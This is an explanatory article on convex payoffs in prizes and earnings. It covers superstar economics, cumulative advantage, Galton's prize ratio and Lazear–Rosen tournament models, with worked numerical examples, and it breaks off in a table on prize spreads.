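# Convex Payoffs in Prizes and Awards: Tournament Theory, Winner-Take-All Rewards and the Link Between Recognition and Quality

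## What a convex payoff is

A payoff is convex when each additional unit of quality raises the reward by more than the one before. Economists use the idea to study prizes, promotions, scientific awards and the earnings of performers, where the person at the top often gets far more money or fame than someone almost as good.

One example is the men's 110 metres hurdles at the first Ultimate Championship, an athletics meeting in Budapest that gives cash instead of medals. On 11 September 2026, Ja'Kobe Tharp won in 12.94 seconds and his American teammate Cordell Tinch came second in 12.95, according to Mile. A Minute.'s *Ingebrigtsen, Duplantis and Russell dominate in wins on Day 1 in Budapest* (2026). Pells (2026), in *Duplantis, Russell, Ingebrigtsen among those cashing in for $150K at Ultimate Championship*, reported that Tharp received $150,000 and a trophy, while second place brought $75,000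 and no trophy. Tharp earned twice as much for being less than 0.1% faster.

The first runner's small lead brings a much larger reward, but this alone doesn't show that the payoff is convex. Two runners give only two points on a graph, and a straight line fits any two points. Convexity depends on how the slope changes, so showing it takes at least three points.

### Linear, concave and convex payoffs

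Quality here means how good a person or a piece of work is, measured separately from the reward. The measure has to be separate because someone who judges novels by the prizes they win cannot then ask whether prizes follow quality. In the hurdles, a runner's time measures quality, but only in one run, and Tinch might well have finished in front on another night.

A payoff function w(q) gives the reward, in money or recognition, for each level of quality q. The table shows four such functions in arbitrary units.

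| Quality q | Linear: 4q | Concave: 8√q | Convex: q² | Convex with a base: 10 + q² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 8 | 11.3 | 4 | 14 |
| 3 | 12 | 13.9 | 9 | 19 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 26 |

The linear, concave and convex columns all start at 0 and end at 16, and differ only in between. The linear payoff adds 4 for each unit of quality. The concave payoff adds 8 for the first unit and about 2 for the fourth, so most of the reward comes from being passable. The convex payoff, q², adds 1, 3, 5 and 7 for successive units, so most of the reward comes from being very good rather than good.

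Formally, a payoff is convex if, between any two levels of quality, its curve runs below the straight line joining their rewards. It is concave if the curve runs above that line. For a smooth payoff, a positive second derivative guarantees convexity. Mathematicians also count a straight line as convex, but the strict sense, in which the slope rises, is the one that matters for prizes. Convexity is different from steepness. A payoff of 1,000q is far steeper than q² everywhere in the table, but its slope is constant.

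### Convex is not the same as more than proportional

People often call top rewards "disproportionate", which is a different property from convexity. A payoff is more than proportional when a 1% rise in quality raises the reward by more than 1%. Economists call the percentage change in reward divided by the percentage change in quality the elasticity. It equals q × w′(q) / w(q), where w(q) is the reward at quality q and w′(q) is the slope.

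The last column of the table shows that a convex payoff can still rise less than proportionally with quality. The payoff 10 + q² is convex everywhere, because adding a base of 10 shifts the curve up without bending it. Its elasticity is 2q² / (10 + q²), which exceeds 1 only when q² is greater than 10, at a quality above about 3.2. Doubling quality from 1 to 2 raises the reward by only 27%, from 11 to 14, while doubling it from 4 to 8 nearly triples the reward, from 26 to 74. A scientist with a secure salary and a small chance of fame could face a payoff that is convex throughout but rises less than proportionally with quality for most of the profession.

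Conversely, a fixed cost is enough to make a linear payoff rise more than proportionally with quality. Suppose a singer earns 10 for each unit of quality, q, and pays 10 for the hall. Her net reward is 10q − 10, a straight line. Doubling her quality from 2 to 4 triples her reward from 10 to 30.

If a payoff is strictly convex and zero quality earns zero, the reward also rises more than in proportion to quality at every positive level of quality. This case is common, which may be why writers so easily use the two terms interchangeably.

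### Skew, convexity and the effect of winning

There are three claims that people run together when they talk about prizes and stars.

- Rewards are skewed: a few people get far more than the typical person. This describes the list of rewards and makes no mention of quality.
- Rewards are convex in quality: the payoff function steepens as quality rises.
- Winning itself adds reward: of two people with equal quality, the one who won the prize ends up with more money or recognition because of the win.

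Any of these can hold without the others. For example, three towns could each have five painters with the same list of incomes, in thousands of dollars.

| Income | Quality in Northtown | Quality in Midtown | Quality in Southtown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 50 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

Incomes are the same in all three towns, so nobody could tell the towns apart by income alone. The top painter takes half the money, and the average income (40) is well above the median (25). In Northtown every painter earns exactly 10 per unit of quality, so the payoff is linear and incomes are skewed only because quality is. In Midtown quality is evenly spaced but the successive steps in income are 5, 10, 25 and 50, so the payoff is convex. In Southtown all five painters are equally good, and the differences in income come from recognition alone.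 Suppose one of them won an early award, which led to a second award and then attracted collectors.

Northtown is a realistic case. Quality itself may have a heavy tail, with values far above the average much more common than under a normal curve. *The fair reward problem* (2019) describes the physicist William Shockley's study of research laboratories in the 1950s, which found that output differed by up to a hundredfold between extreme individuals. Shockley argued that modest differences in personal attributes can produce very large differences in output. If attributes multiply, for example, a researcher who is 50% better at each of eight necessary steps produces about 26 times as much. Whether a payoff is convex can therefore depend on where one measures quality, since pay that is linear in papers published may be sharply convex in the attributes that produce the papers.

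Midtown's mechanism is just as general. *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness* (2014) explains, in the context of financial losses, that a strictly convex function stretches values above the median more than those below it. A symmetric spread of inputs therefore produces outputs with a long upper tail. Convex payoffs would be expected to produce skew, but skew is weak evidence of convexity because many other things also produce it. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (2026) treats the two separately in its survey of earlier work, discussing first convex rewards in markets where one product can serve everyone and then random processes that produce heavy tails from very simple rules.

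Much of the writing on stars reports their income but not their quality. Clement (2002), in *Perfectly Competitive Superstars*, asks why U2 earned $69 million in a year when Aerosmith earned $25 million. There is no agreed unit of quality for rock bands, so these figures show that earnings are unequal but not whether the payoff is convex.

Comparing the spread of rewards with the spread of quality is a better test. *Inequalities, chance and success in sport competitions* (2019) reports that footballers' goals are much less unequally distributed than their incomes. In Northtown the two spreads would match, so the comparison is evidence against a payoff strictly proportional to goals. It shows little more than that, since clubs also pay for defending, passing and shirt sales. The same paper suggests that tennis players in the late rounds at Wimbledon probably do not differ in talent as steeply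 as they do in prize money. That seems plausible, though the differences in talent are judged rather than measured.

*The fair reward problem* treats the difference between two distributions as evidence about luck. It models merit with a lognormal distribution, the long-tailed curve that arises when many factors multiply, and success with a Pareto distribution, which has a longer tail. It calls the difference a "skill-success gap" that contains a lucky group and an unlucky one. But a suitably convex payoff would turn the lognormal distribution of merit into the Pareto distribution of success without any luck. So although the gap is real, the distributions alone cannot show how much of it is due to luck.

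A prize can also make the payoff curve convex by itself. Suppose painters earn 10 per unit of quality and a jury awards prizes worth another 50. Painters of quality 3 or below never win, those of quality 4 win one time in ten, and those of quality 5 win four times in ten. Average earnings for qualities 1 to 5 are then 10, 20, 30, 45 and 70, a convex curve that bends upward from quality 3. But a painter of quality 4 who wins earns 90, more than the 50 earned by a painter of quality 5 who loses. Most of the difference in earnings between good painters is due to the jury's decisions.

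### Contests and reputations

Organisers set some payoffs through written rules. In a rank-order tournament, such as the Budapest meeting, prizes are fixed in advance and depend only on the order of finish. SuperSport's *world athletics ultimate champs all you need to know* lists individual prizes of $150,000, $75,000, $40,000 and $25,000 for the first four places, falling to $2,000 for sixteenth. The money came from a $10 million fund that World Athletics, the sport's governing body, describes as the largest in the history of track and field.

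Prizes of this kind steepen towards first place when plotted against rank, but whether they steepen against quality depends on how far apart the runners happen to finish. In the hurdles, the hundredth of a second between first and second was worth $75,000, while each of the six hundredths between second and third was worth about $5,800. That looks strongly convex. In the men's 5,000 metres on the same evening, with the same prizes, Jakob Ingebrigtsen won by 0.81 seconds and only 0.08 seconds separated second from third. A hundredth was worth about $900 between first and second and about $4,400 between second and third, the opposite pattern. Across the top three in the seven individual finals that night, the reward per unit of performance rose towards first place in four and fell in three.

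Winner-take-all is the extreme prize schedule, in which the top performer gets the whole fund. Budapest's prize money was less concentrated, with the winner receiving 39% of the $386,000 paid across sixteen individual prizes, but trophies went only to the winner.

Other payoffs emerge from a market without anyone designing them. The best-known example is the superstar effect, which the economist Sherwin Rosen modelled in 1981. Small differences in talent become large differences in earnings because the best can serve a large market.

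Cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect, occurs when past recognition brings a person more recognition than others get for work of the same quality. The sociologist Robert Merton named it after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. His paper *The Matthew Effect in Science* drew on interviews with American Nobel laureates and on scientists' diaries, letters and notebooks. Merton used the term "forty-first chair" for the position of someone who is as deserving as the French Academy's members but is left out because it has only forty seats. The limit on seats can create a difference in recognition between people of equal quality, as in Southtown. Cumulative advantage concerns the effect of winning, so it could operate even if pay were linear in quality.

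### Why a convex payoff makes risk attractive

The shape of a payoff curve matters to people choosing what to work on, because it changes the value of a gamble. Suppose a researcher can choose a safe project that will have quality 2, or a bold one that is equally likely to have quality 4 or 0. The average quality is 2 either way.

In the table above, the linear, concave and convex payoffs all give 0 for failure and 16 for success, so the bold project is worth 8 on average under each. The safe project is worth 8 under the linear payoff, 11.3 under the concave one and 4 under the convex one. A researcher who cares about the average reward is therefore indifferent between the projects under the linear payoff, but prefers the safe project under the concave payoff and the bold project under the convex one.

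This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906. For a convex payoff, the average of the rewards is at least as large as the reward for the average quality:

E[w(q)] ≥ w(E[q])

where E stands for the average over the possible outcomes. For a concave payoff the sign turns round. With w = q² the difference between the two sides is exactly the variance of quality, here 8 − 4 = 4, so every increase in spread is worth having. It is even worth paying for. The bold project beats the safe one whenever its chance of success is above one in four, and at one in four its average quality is 1, half that of the safe project. A convex payoff can therefore lead people to choose work that is worse on average.

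The argument assumes that people care about the average reward, and many don't. If the researcher's satisfaction grows with the square root of her income, a payoff of q² gives her a satisfaction of exactly q, and she no longer prefers risk. For her to prefer it, the value of the reward to her must be convex. Financial obligations such as a mortgage can make that value much less convex than the payoff itself.

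Steep rewards at the top need not produce boldness, for other reasons too. Funding agencies complain that they struggle to attract high-risk, high-return projects, and Gross and Bergstrom (2023), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, use an economic model of contracts to explain why. People who hand out rewards can't easily tell whether a project failed because the researcher made a brave choice or because the researcher was lazy, so rewards that guard against laziness also punish bravery. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, by contrast, finds that standard prizes in ordinary tournaments lead contestants to take more risk and make less effort when they can choose the spread of their output as well as its average level. Jensen's inequality identifies one incentive to take risks, but whether people take them also depends on the other incentives they face.

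### Which studies bear on which claim

A researcher can show skew with just a list of incomes, citations or prizes. Showing convexity requires pairing each reward with a separate measure of quality. That measure must be on a cardinal scale, where equal differences in score represent equal differences in quality.

Measuring the effect of winning requires comparing winners with non-winners of equal quality. One way to do this is a near-miss comparison, which statisticians call regression discontinuity. It compares applicants just above a cutoff with those just below, who are alike except that some got the award. A large jump in later success at the cutoff is good evidence that winning matters, but it gives almost no information about the payoff's curvature, because the comparison covers only one level of quality.

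Studies that vary the prize, for instance by comparing contests with larger and smaller first prizes, show how it affects effort, risk-taking and the decision to enter. Because these studies take the prize schedule as given, they can test whether convex rewards make people gamble, but not whether rewards outside the contest are convex. Theoretical models show what must be true of buyers, contestants or judges for a convex payoff to arise.

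## Market models: why talent can earn more than in proportion

In his 1981 article *The Economics of Superstars*, Sherwin Rosen sought to explain why first-rank performers earn so much more than those in the second rank, even though most consumers, in words quoted by Clement, "would have difficulty detecting more than minor differences" between them. In his explanation, buyers know how good everyone is, sellers compete, and better sellers are free to serve more people, with no role for juries or luck.

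### What buyers will pay

Suppose someone goes to n concerts, each of quality z. Rosen assumed that her enjoyment depends on the product nz, so two concerts of quality 3 please her as much as three of quality 2. Each concert costs her the ticket price p(z) plus an amount s for her time that doesn't depend on the concert's quality. One unit of enjoyment therefore costs her (p(z) + s)/z.

If all buyers are alike, that cost has to be the same for every singer who sells any tickets, because a dearer singer would face an empty hall. Writing v for the common cost gives

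p(z) = vz − s

so price is linear in quality. Take v = $20 and s = $30. A ticket costs $10 at quality 2, $30 at quality 3 and $50 at quality 4. A buyer who wants 12 units of enjoyment can hear six concerts of quality 2 or three of quality 4, and spends $240 in money and time either way. Below quality 1.5 nobody comes, even for nothing.

Doubling quality from 2 to 4 raises the price fivefold. The price rises more than in proportion to quality, but it isn't convex, because each further unit of quality adds the same $20. A lot of mediocre singing is a poor replacement for a little good singing, here because it uses up more evenings. Economists call this imperfect substitution. In *Superstars*, Schulze repeats Rosen's example of a surgeon who is 10% more successful at saving lives and can charge over 10% more.

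### How sellers make earnings convex

The convexity comes from the seller's side. Let q be a singer's talent, and suppose for now that the quality of her concerts equals it. She chooses how many tickets to sell, m, at a cost C(m) that rises ever faster, since each further concert is more tiring than the last. Her net earnings are

R(q) = (vq − s)m − C(m)

The singer adds buyers until serving the next one costs as much as that buyer pays, which happens when vq − s = C′(m). A better singer gets a higher price, so she serves more buyers.

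Now make her slightly more talented. The price she gets from each of her m buyers rises by v per unit of talent, so

R′ = vm

She will also sell a few more tickets, but this makes no difference at the margin, because the last buyer was only just worth serving. The slope of her earnings is therefore proportional to the size of her market, which itself grows with her talent. Differentiating the condition for m gives dm/dq = v/C″, and so

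R″ = v²/C″

This is positive whenever each additional buyer costs more to serve than the one before.

In the simplest case, s = 0 and C = m²/2. The singer then sells m = vq tickets at a price of vq, takes in v²q², spends half of it, and keeps R = v²q²/2. Someone with twice the talent charges twice as much to twice as many people and earns four times as much. A positive time cost makes the difference larger. With v = 1 and s = 1, net earnings are (q − 1)²/2, and doubling talent from 2 to 4 raises them ninefold, from 0.5 to 4.5.

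The result doesn't depend on the quadratic. For any fixed number of tickets, earnings rise in a straight line with talent, and more steeply for a larger audience. A singer who can choose her audience picks whichever line is highest at her level of talent, so her earnings follow the upper edge of these lines, which can only bend upwards.

The same reasoning applies to employees if "market size" means the size of the job. Scheuer and Werning (2015), in *The Taxation of Superstars*, study models in which better workers end up in jobs with more resources. Suppose one manager would add 0.1% more to a firm's value than the next candidate. That difference is worth $1 million at a firm worth $1 billion and $100 million at a firm worth $100 billion, so the largest firms outbid the others for the best managers, and pay rises most steeply at the top. Scheuer and Werning write that, in principle, someone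 barely 5% more productive could earn ten times as much.

A convex pay schedule also makes earnings more sensitive to taxes, because extra effort can win a better job as well as higher pay in the current one. Drawing on estimates for chief executives, Scheuer and Werning calculate that if a 1% increase in the share of pay people keep after tax raises earnings by 0.25% when nobody changes jobs, it raises them by 1% when people can move.

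### Crowding and the quality of the service

A larger audience can also lower the quality of a service. A concert, for example, is better in a moderately sized hall than in a baseball stadium, so Rosen allowed quality to depend on both talent and market size. The table shows three illustrative cases, with v = 1 and no other costs for buyer or seller.

| Quality heard by an audience of m | Most profitable audience | Earnings | Effect of doubling talent |
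|---|---|---|---|
| q − m | q/2 | q²/4 | 4 times |
| q − m/q | q²/2 | q³/4 | 8 times |
| q − m/q² | q³/2 | q⁴/4 | 16 times |

In the top row, each extra listener lowers the quality of the performance by the same amount, whoever is singing. In the middle row, a singer with twice the talent loses half as much quality per listener, and in the bottom row a quarter as much. In every row, the singer stops admitting people when crowding has halved the quality of the concert. She can admit more people before reaching that point if each one lowers the quality less, so the advantage of talent depends heavily on how much quality a more talented singer loses with each extra listener.

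Rosen added that earnings are convex in talent only if the quality of the service doesn't flatten too quickly as talent rises. Suppose quality z is the square root of talent q, there is no crowding (s = 0), and cost is quadratic. Earnings are still v²z²/2, but z² now equals q, so earnings are linear in talent. If quality were the cube root of talent, earnings would be concave. As with Shockley's researchers, the shape of the payoff depends on where one measures quality.

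### Buyers who differ

Real buyers differ in their time cost s, which is low for a connoisseur who can enjoy a difficult work with little preparation and high for a novice. Rosen conjectured that these differences would make price itself convex in quality, which would add to the convexity of earnings.

In one proposed counterexample, prices rise more slowly with talent towards the top. It assumes that artists are spread evenly by talent and buyers evenly by time cost, and it pairs connoisseurs with the best artists. This pattern is somewhat plausible, because an artist whom only a few experts appreciate can't charge much, however good the work is. Picasso, for example, sold prints to connoisseurs at rather low prices for someone of his reputation.

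But the counterexample fails in Rosen's own setting because it holds fixed the number of works each buyer purchases, whereas Rosen's buyers choose both number and quality. Suppose the price schedule is concave, with qualities 1, 2 and 3 costing $1, $4 and $5. Quality 2 costs (4 + s)/2 per unit of enjoyment and quality 3 costs (5 + s)/3, which is lower whatever s is. Neither connoisseurs nor novices buy quality 2, so its seller has to cut the price to $3 or less to attract anyone. The schedule is then a straight line at $3 and convex at any lower price.

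Concave prices can arise where each buyer wants exactly one of something. A person getting divorced needs one lawyer, and can't hire half as much of a lawyer who is twice as good. Suppose three lawyers charge a concave schedule of $1,000, $4,000 and $5,000. A client who values their services at $2,000, $6,000 and $6,500 does best with the middle one. A client with more at stake may choose the best lawyer, and one with less at stake may choose the cheapest, so all three can find work. The shape of the price schedule then depends on how many buyers of each kind there are and whom they hire.

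Earnings may be convex in quality even when price is concave, because sellers who get higher prices also sell more. For example, if price rises with the 0.8 power of quality and selling m units costs m²/2, the seller's net earnings rise with the 1.6 power.

### Why a few sellers can take the whole market

Nothing so far explains why there are only a few stars. Rosen attributed convexity to imperfect substitution, and the concentration of sales on a few people to joint consumption, meaning that one performance can serve many buyers at once. Schulze divides the explanation in the same way. Imperfect substitution alone, however, does not necessarily make earnings convex. A surgeon who can do at most 200 operations a year earns 200(vq − s), which is linear in her skill. Imperfect substitution makes her fees more than proportional to her skill, but her earnings become convex only if better surgeons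 also treat more patients, or if patients differ in a way that makes the fees themselves convex.

With joint consumption, many people can use the same product. Supplying a recording to one more listener costs almost nothing, so C″ is close to zero and v/C″, the rate at which the market grows with talent, is very large. In the limit, the best singer serves everybody, and her income depends on her lead over the next best. If each of a hundred million buyers would pay one cent more for her recording than for her closest rival's, the lead is worth $1 million.

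*Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005) points out that to be both extremely popular and extremely rich, a star has to be better than her rivals, but not by too much. If several singers share the top level of talent, one may sell to everyone, but the others are ready to replace her, so she can charge no more than her average cost and stays poor. If one singer is far better than the rest, she is a monopolist and may do best by charging a high price and selling to only a fraction of the public.

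The economists Lex Borghans and Loek Groot argued that talent and copying aren't enough to produce superstar incomes. Adler gives a two-person version of their proof. Two buyers each value artist A's work at $1 and artist B's at $2. When each artist can serve only one buyer, A charges $1 and B charges $2. If copying becomes free, B can serve both buyers, but so can A, who would accept almost any price rather than sell nothing. B can therefore charge each buyer no more than the $1 difference, and still earns $2 in total.

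The arithmetic is the same for a hundred buyers and a hundred artists whose work is worth $1, $2 and so on up to $100. Copying leaves the best artist's income at $100 and reduces the other ninety-nine artists' incomes to zero. She gains from copying only if the market is large compared with the number of artists. With ten thousand buyers, she would earn $10,000 from the same $1 lead over the second-best artist.

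### Convex earnings without dominant sellers

Joint consumption can't fully explain very high top earnings, because they also occur in trades where nobody can copy the work. *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars* (Perri, 2012) derives convex earnings without joint consumption or imperfect substitution. In this model, buyers value one unit of quality 5 exactly as much as five units of quality 1, so price is proportional to quality. Each seller's costs rise faster than output, so nobody can serve a large share of the market. Free entry at the lowest quality keeps profits there at zero, but sellers can't simply choose to become stars.

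One of Perri's numerical examples has 75 ordinary sellers and 5 stars.

| | Ordinary seller | Star |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1 | 5 |
| Price | $1 | $5 |
| Units sold by each | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Revenue of each | $0.50 | $12.50 |
| Group's share of units sold | 75% | 25% |
| Group's share of revenue | 37.5% | 62.5% |

In Perri's example, a star has five times the quality and 25 times the revenue of an ordinary seller, yet sells only 5% of the market's output. Perri chose the numbers for simplicity and to keep stars a small percentage of sellers. He notes that the stars' share of revenue is close to that of the top acts at American concerts in 1982, when 5% of artists took 62% of revenue. The resemblance shows that an ordinary competitive market can be that unequal, but not that the top acts were five times as good, because the example assumes that difference in quality.

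The result requires that costs don't rise too quickly with quality. If they rise in proportion to it, a better seller charges more but has no reason to sell more, and revenue is a straight line in quality. If they rise faster than that, revenue is concave. (These thresholds hold when cost is a power of quality. Perri shows that for more general costs the condition is less tidy.)

In the example above, revenue rises with the square of quality, so a seller who is 1% better takes in about 2% more. That increase is too small to support Rosen's most striking claim, that tiny differences in talent can become huge differences in income. For concerts, surgery and other work that people do in person, convexity alone is a weak explanation of very large income gaps, because the stars must also be much better, or buyers must at least think they are.

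### Stars who are no more talented

Moshe Adler argued in 1985 that stars need not be more talented than other artists. In his account, many artists have enough talent for stardom, but only a few can become stars because fans gain from sharing a star with other fans. People enjoy an artist more as they learn more about the work, and they learn partly by talking to friends and reading the press. Both are easier when the artist is popular.

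Suppose two singers, Ana and Bea, are equally good. Each listener values either singer's music at $10 and gets a further $5 from following the singer everyone else follows. If everyone follows Ana, she can charge almost $5 without losing anyone, even if Bea gives her music away. With a million listeners, Ana then earns nearly $5 million and Bea earns nothing. Even if Bea were somewhat better, and her free music were worth $12 to each listener, Ana would keep every listener at any price below $3, because no fan gains by switching alone.

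Under Rosen's assumptions, an equally good rival could undercut the star and take her customers, so the star's price could not stay far above cost. In Adler's model, fans won't leave the star for a cheaper singer who is little known. Borghans and Groot rejected his account and proposed instead that stars earn high incomes because people like to watch someone known to be the best. Adler replied that if a lower price already makes up for lower talent, being the best can't justify a further premium. He argued that being the most popular can, which makes their explanation the same as his.

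In Adler's model, Ana first gets ahead by chance. Listeners try artists at random, she happens to attract slightly more of them, and others then switch to her because she is popular. Artists can also improve their chances. Authors have bought their own books to push them onto bestseller lists, and musicians have bribed disc jockeys.

Borghans and Groot objected that if many people could be the star, they would spend the star's income on competing for the position. Adler answered that each would spend little because each has a small chance of winning. With a hundred equally placed singers and a star income of $10 million, nobody would spend more than $100,000 on promotion, and the winner would keep at least $9.9 million. The winner can therefore still get rich, but if all hundred singers spent $100,000, they would spend $10 million in total, so the objection is right about singers as a group.

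Adler's account also raises a problem for measuring talent by asking audiences. Listeners enjoy the star's work more because they know it better, and so conclude that the star is more talented. Their ratings would then rise with fame even if talent didn't.

A third possibility is that audiences follow past success because it is informative. In 1988 the economist Glenn MacDonald defined talent as the probability of giving a good performance, which audiences can learn only from an artist's record. Suppose half of all newcomers perform well 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. A newcomer then has a 60% chance of performing well. After one good performance, the chance that the next will be good rises to 75%, and after one bad performance it falls to 37.5%. Artists who get bad reviews leave, while those who get good ones charge more and play to larger crowds. In this model, established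 performers are more popular because audiences can expect better performances from them.

### Success that breeds success

Scientists can't read everything, so they have a practical reason to follow reputations. Merton cites evidence that about half the research reports in core psychology journals reached 1% or less of psychologists within a couple of months, and that the author's identity influenced 15 to 23% of psychologists' choices of what to read. So when a famous scientist and an unknown one make the same discovery independently, or write a paper together, most of the credit goes to the famous one. Merton also retells a story in which a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science rejected a manuscript that was missing its author's name, then found merit in it after learning that the author was the physicist Lord Rayleigh.

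Merton used "cumulative advantage" for a wider process in which recognition also brings money, equipment and promising students, which improve later work. Six American universities produced 22% of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but 69% of the PhDs who later won Nobel prizes. These figures can't separate what the universities did for their students from their success in attracting good ones, and Merton describes both. A comparison of scientists whose current work is equally good would capture the extra credit that goes to famous names but miss any advantage that had already improved their work.

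Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, gave cumulative advantage a mathematical form in 1976. In his model, the more citations a paper already has, the more likely it is to get the next one. Failure to be cited takes nothing away from a paper, unlike in the verse from Matthew, where those who have little lose even that.

A simple version starts with two equally good papers that have one citation each. Each new citation goes to one of them with a probability equal to its share of the citations so far. The first new citation is equally likely to go to either paper, and the paper that gets it has a two-in-three chance of getting the next. By the time the papers have 100 citations between them, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely, so about half the time one paper has at least three times as many as the other. If a fair coin had decided each new citation, the chance of so large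 a gap would have been less than one in a million.

With many competitors, the same kind of rule produces a heavy tail. In Schulze's version for records, each buyer usually picks a record with probability proportional to its past sales, and occasionally picks one that nobody has bought. If new choices are rare, the share of records with exactly i buyers settles at 1/[i(i + 1)], even if all the records are equally good. Half have one buyer, a sixth have two and a twelfth have three, but one in a hundred has at least a hundred.

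But the rule can also magnify differences in quality. Suppose one paper is 10% better than another and attracts citations 10% faster at any given number of existing citations. Leaving chance aside, if both start with one citation, the better paper will have about 2,000 when the other reaches 1,000. A paper that is 20% better will have about 4,000. The payoff is then convex in quality even though nobody pays and there is no prize. Fame that spreads by word of mouth could work the same way if each admirer recruits more.

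### Where the predictions differ

The models differ on how two equally talented people would fare. In the models of Rosen and Perri, they earn the same if costs rise with output. If copying is free and Rosen's assumptions hold, one of them may serve the whole market but would not get rich. In the models of Adler and Price, one can become a star while the other stays unknown, and their positions could be reversed if the same history ran again.

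Better information about quality would help to separate Adler's account from Merton's. Scientists who could see the quality of all work at a glance would have little reason to go by the author's name, so unknown authors should gain. Adler's fans would stay with their star even if they knew that another singer was just as good, because they would still want a star in common. They would scatter only if they couldn't find out what other people were listening to. The best performers in Rosen's model would keep their audiences even then.

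If Rosen is right about joint consumption, cheaper copying should concentrate sales on fewer people. Perri's model instead links rising inequality to a wider gap in perceived quality, and he uses dentistry as an example of a trade where copying can't be the cause. The real earnings of the best-paid American dentists tripled between 1979 and 1989, while average earnings in the profession rose only slightly. One suggested reason is growing demand for cosmetic work, which would have increased the value of the best dentists even though none of them could serve the whole national market.

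A list of sales or earnings can't show whether Adler is right. The formula 1/[i(i + 1)] closely fits the share of performers with i gold records in the United States from 1958 to 1989, and some economists took this as support for Adler. Schulze objects that buyers could produce the same pattern by choosing what they think is best, if their tastes vary somewhat.

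## Tournament models: how fixed prizes turn small leads into large rewards

In a rank-order tournament such as the Budapest athletics meeting, the organiser rather than the market sets the rewards. Economists did not work out why anyone might pay people by rank until around 1980, but the statistician Francis Galton had asked much earlier how large the prizes should be.

### Galton's three to one

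Galton (1902), in *The most suitable proportion between the values of first and second prizes*, supposed that £100 was available for two prizes and asked how to divide it. His answer was to reward each winner in proportion to his lead over the third competitor, who gets nothing. If Q1, Q2 and Q3 are the average performances of the top three, the prizes W1 and W2 should satisfy

W1/W2 = (Q1 − Q3)/(Q2 − Q3)

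Galton assumed that performance follows a normal curve and estimated the gaps by a rough method. The statistician Karl Pearson gives the results of a more exact calculation in *Life of Francis Galton*.

| Competitors | First prize | Second prize | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £71.90 | £28.10 | 2.6 |
| 100 | £73.60 | £26.40 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | £74.10 | £25.90 | 2.9 |

If performance is normally distributed among 100 competitors, the first is on average 0.36 standard deviations ahead of the second, who is 0.20 ahead of the third. The first's average lead over the third is therefore 0.56, which is 2.8 times the second's. As the field grows, the gap between first and second approaches twice the gap between second and third, and the ratio of their leads over the third approaches 3. The ratio is 2 if performance is spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, and 5 if it has a heavy tail in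 which performance is a quarter as likely to exceed twice a given value as to exceed the value itself.

The best competitors stand far apart because so few people are at their level. Pearson put the gap between the 50th and 51st of 100 people at a tenth of the gap between the top two (it is closer to a fourteenth). He thought we should expect the top few candidates in an examination to be separated by many more marks than those in the middle.

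Galton chose prizes of £75 for first place, £25 for second and nothing for third so that they would be proportional to each competitor's average lead over third place. Plotted against average performance, the prizes therefore lie on a straight line, even though they look top-heavy.

The Budapest prizes come close to his rule. First place paid $110,000 more than third, and second place paid $35,000 more than third, a ratio of 3.1. But the rule fits only on average, because the gaps between finishers vary so much from race to race. Based on the actual times, it would give Tharp 54% of the money for the top two hurdlers, and Ingebrigtsen 92% of the money for the top two in the 5,000 metres. In a large field with a normal-like tail, the winner's share under the rule is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50% and 100%.

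Moldovanu and Sela (2000), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, call Galton's answer somewhat arbitrary because he never stated what the organiser wanted to achieve. He also took the performances as given, so the prizes in his problem had no effect on how hard anybody tried.

### Prizes as a way of paying for effort

In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) asked what prizes would make people work well. McLaughlin (2020) reports in *Sherwin Rosen* that the paper had 1,879 citations by April 2020, more than twice as many as *The Economics of Superstars*.

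In the model, two identical workers compete. Each produces

q = μ + ε

where μ is effort and ε is luck, which averages zero. (Lazear and Rosen had in mind years of investment in skill, but "effort" will do.) The employer can see who produced more but can't separate effort from luck. The worker with the higher output gets W1 and the other gets W2. Effort costs the worker C(μ), which rises ever faster.

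Let G(d) be the chance of winning for a worker whose effort exceeds her opponent's by d, and let g(d) be the slope of G. If the opponent's effort is m, her expected net reward is

W2 + (W1 − W2)G(μ − m) − C(μ)

One more unit of effort raises her chance of winning by g(μ − m), so she adds effort until its extra cost equals that increase times the prize spread, W1 − W2. Identical workers choose the same effort, which makes the difference zero:

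C′(μ) = (W1 − W2)g(0)

Effort depends on the spread between the prizes, and their level affects only whether people enter. Since both workers try equally hard, each wins half the time and luck alone determines the winner. Both still keep up their effort because either would lose more often if she relaxed.

Suppose each unit of output is worth V to employers. Competition for workers raises prizes until employers make no profit, so the average prize equals the value of average output:

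(W1 + W2)/2 = Vμ

A worker's average net reward is then Vμ − C(μ), which is greatest when C′(μ) = V. Workers would leave an employer with any other spread for one whose spread produced that level of effort. The equilibrium spread is therefore V/g(0).

If an employer instead pays a piece rate of V for each unit of output, the worker also chooses the effort at which C′(μ) = V. So when workers are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average income, tournaments and piece rates lead to the same effort, average pay and efficiency.

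### A worked example

If V = 1 and C(μ) = μ²/200, the marginal cost of effort is μ/100, so the efficient effort is 100, which costs the worker 50. If luck is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then g(0) = 1/(2σ√π). With σ = 40, g(0) is about 0.00705, and the prize spread has to be about 142. The winner gets 171 and the loser gets 29.

Lazear and Rosen interpret this as a bet. Each worker earns her expected output, 100, and stakes 71 on winning. The winner collects the loser's stake.

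The winner produces 45 more than the loser on average, so a piece rate would pay her 45 more, but the tournament pays her 142 more. If luck is normally distributed, the prize spread is π (about 3.1) times the average value of the winner's lead, whatever the values of V and σ.

More luck requires a larger spread, because each unit of effort then does less to change the result.

| Standard deviation of luck | Spread | Winner's prize | Loser's prize | Do both workers choose an effort of 100? |
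|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 118 | 82 | No |
| 30 | 106 | 153 | 47 | Yes |
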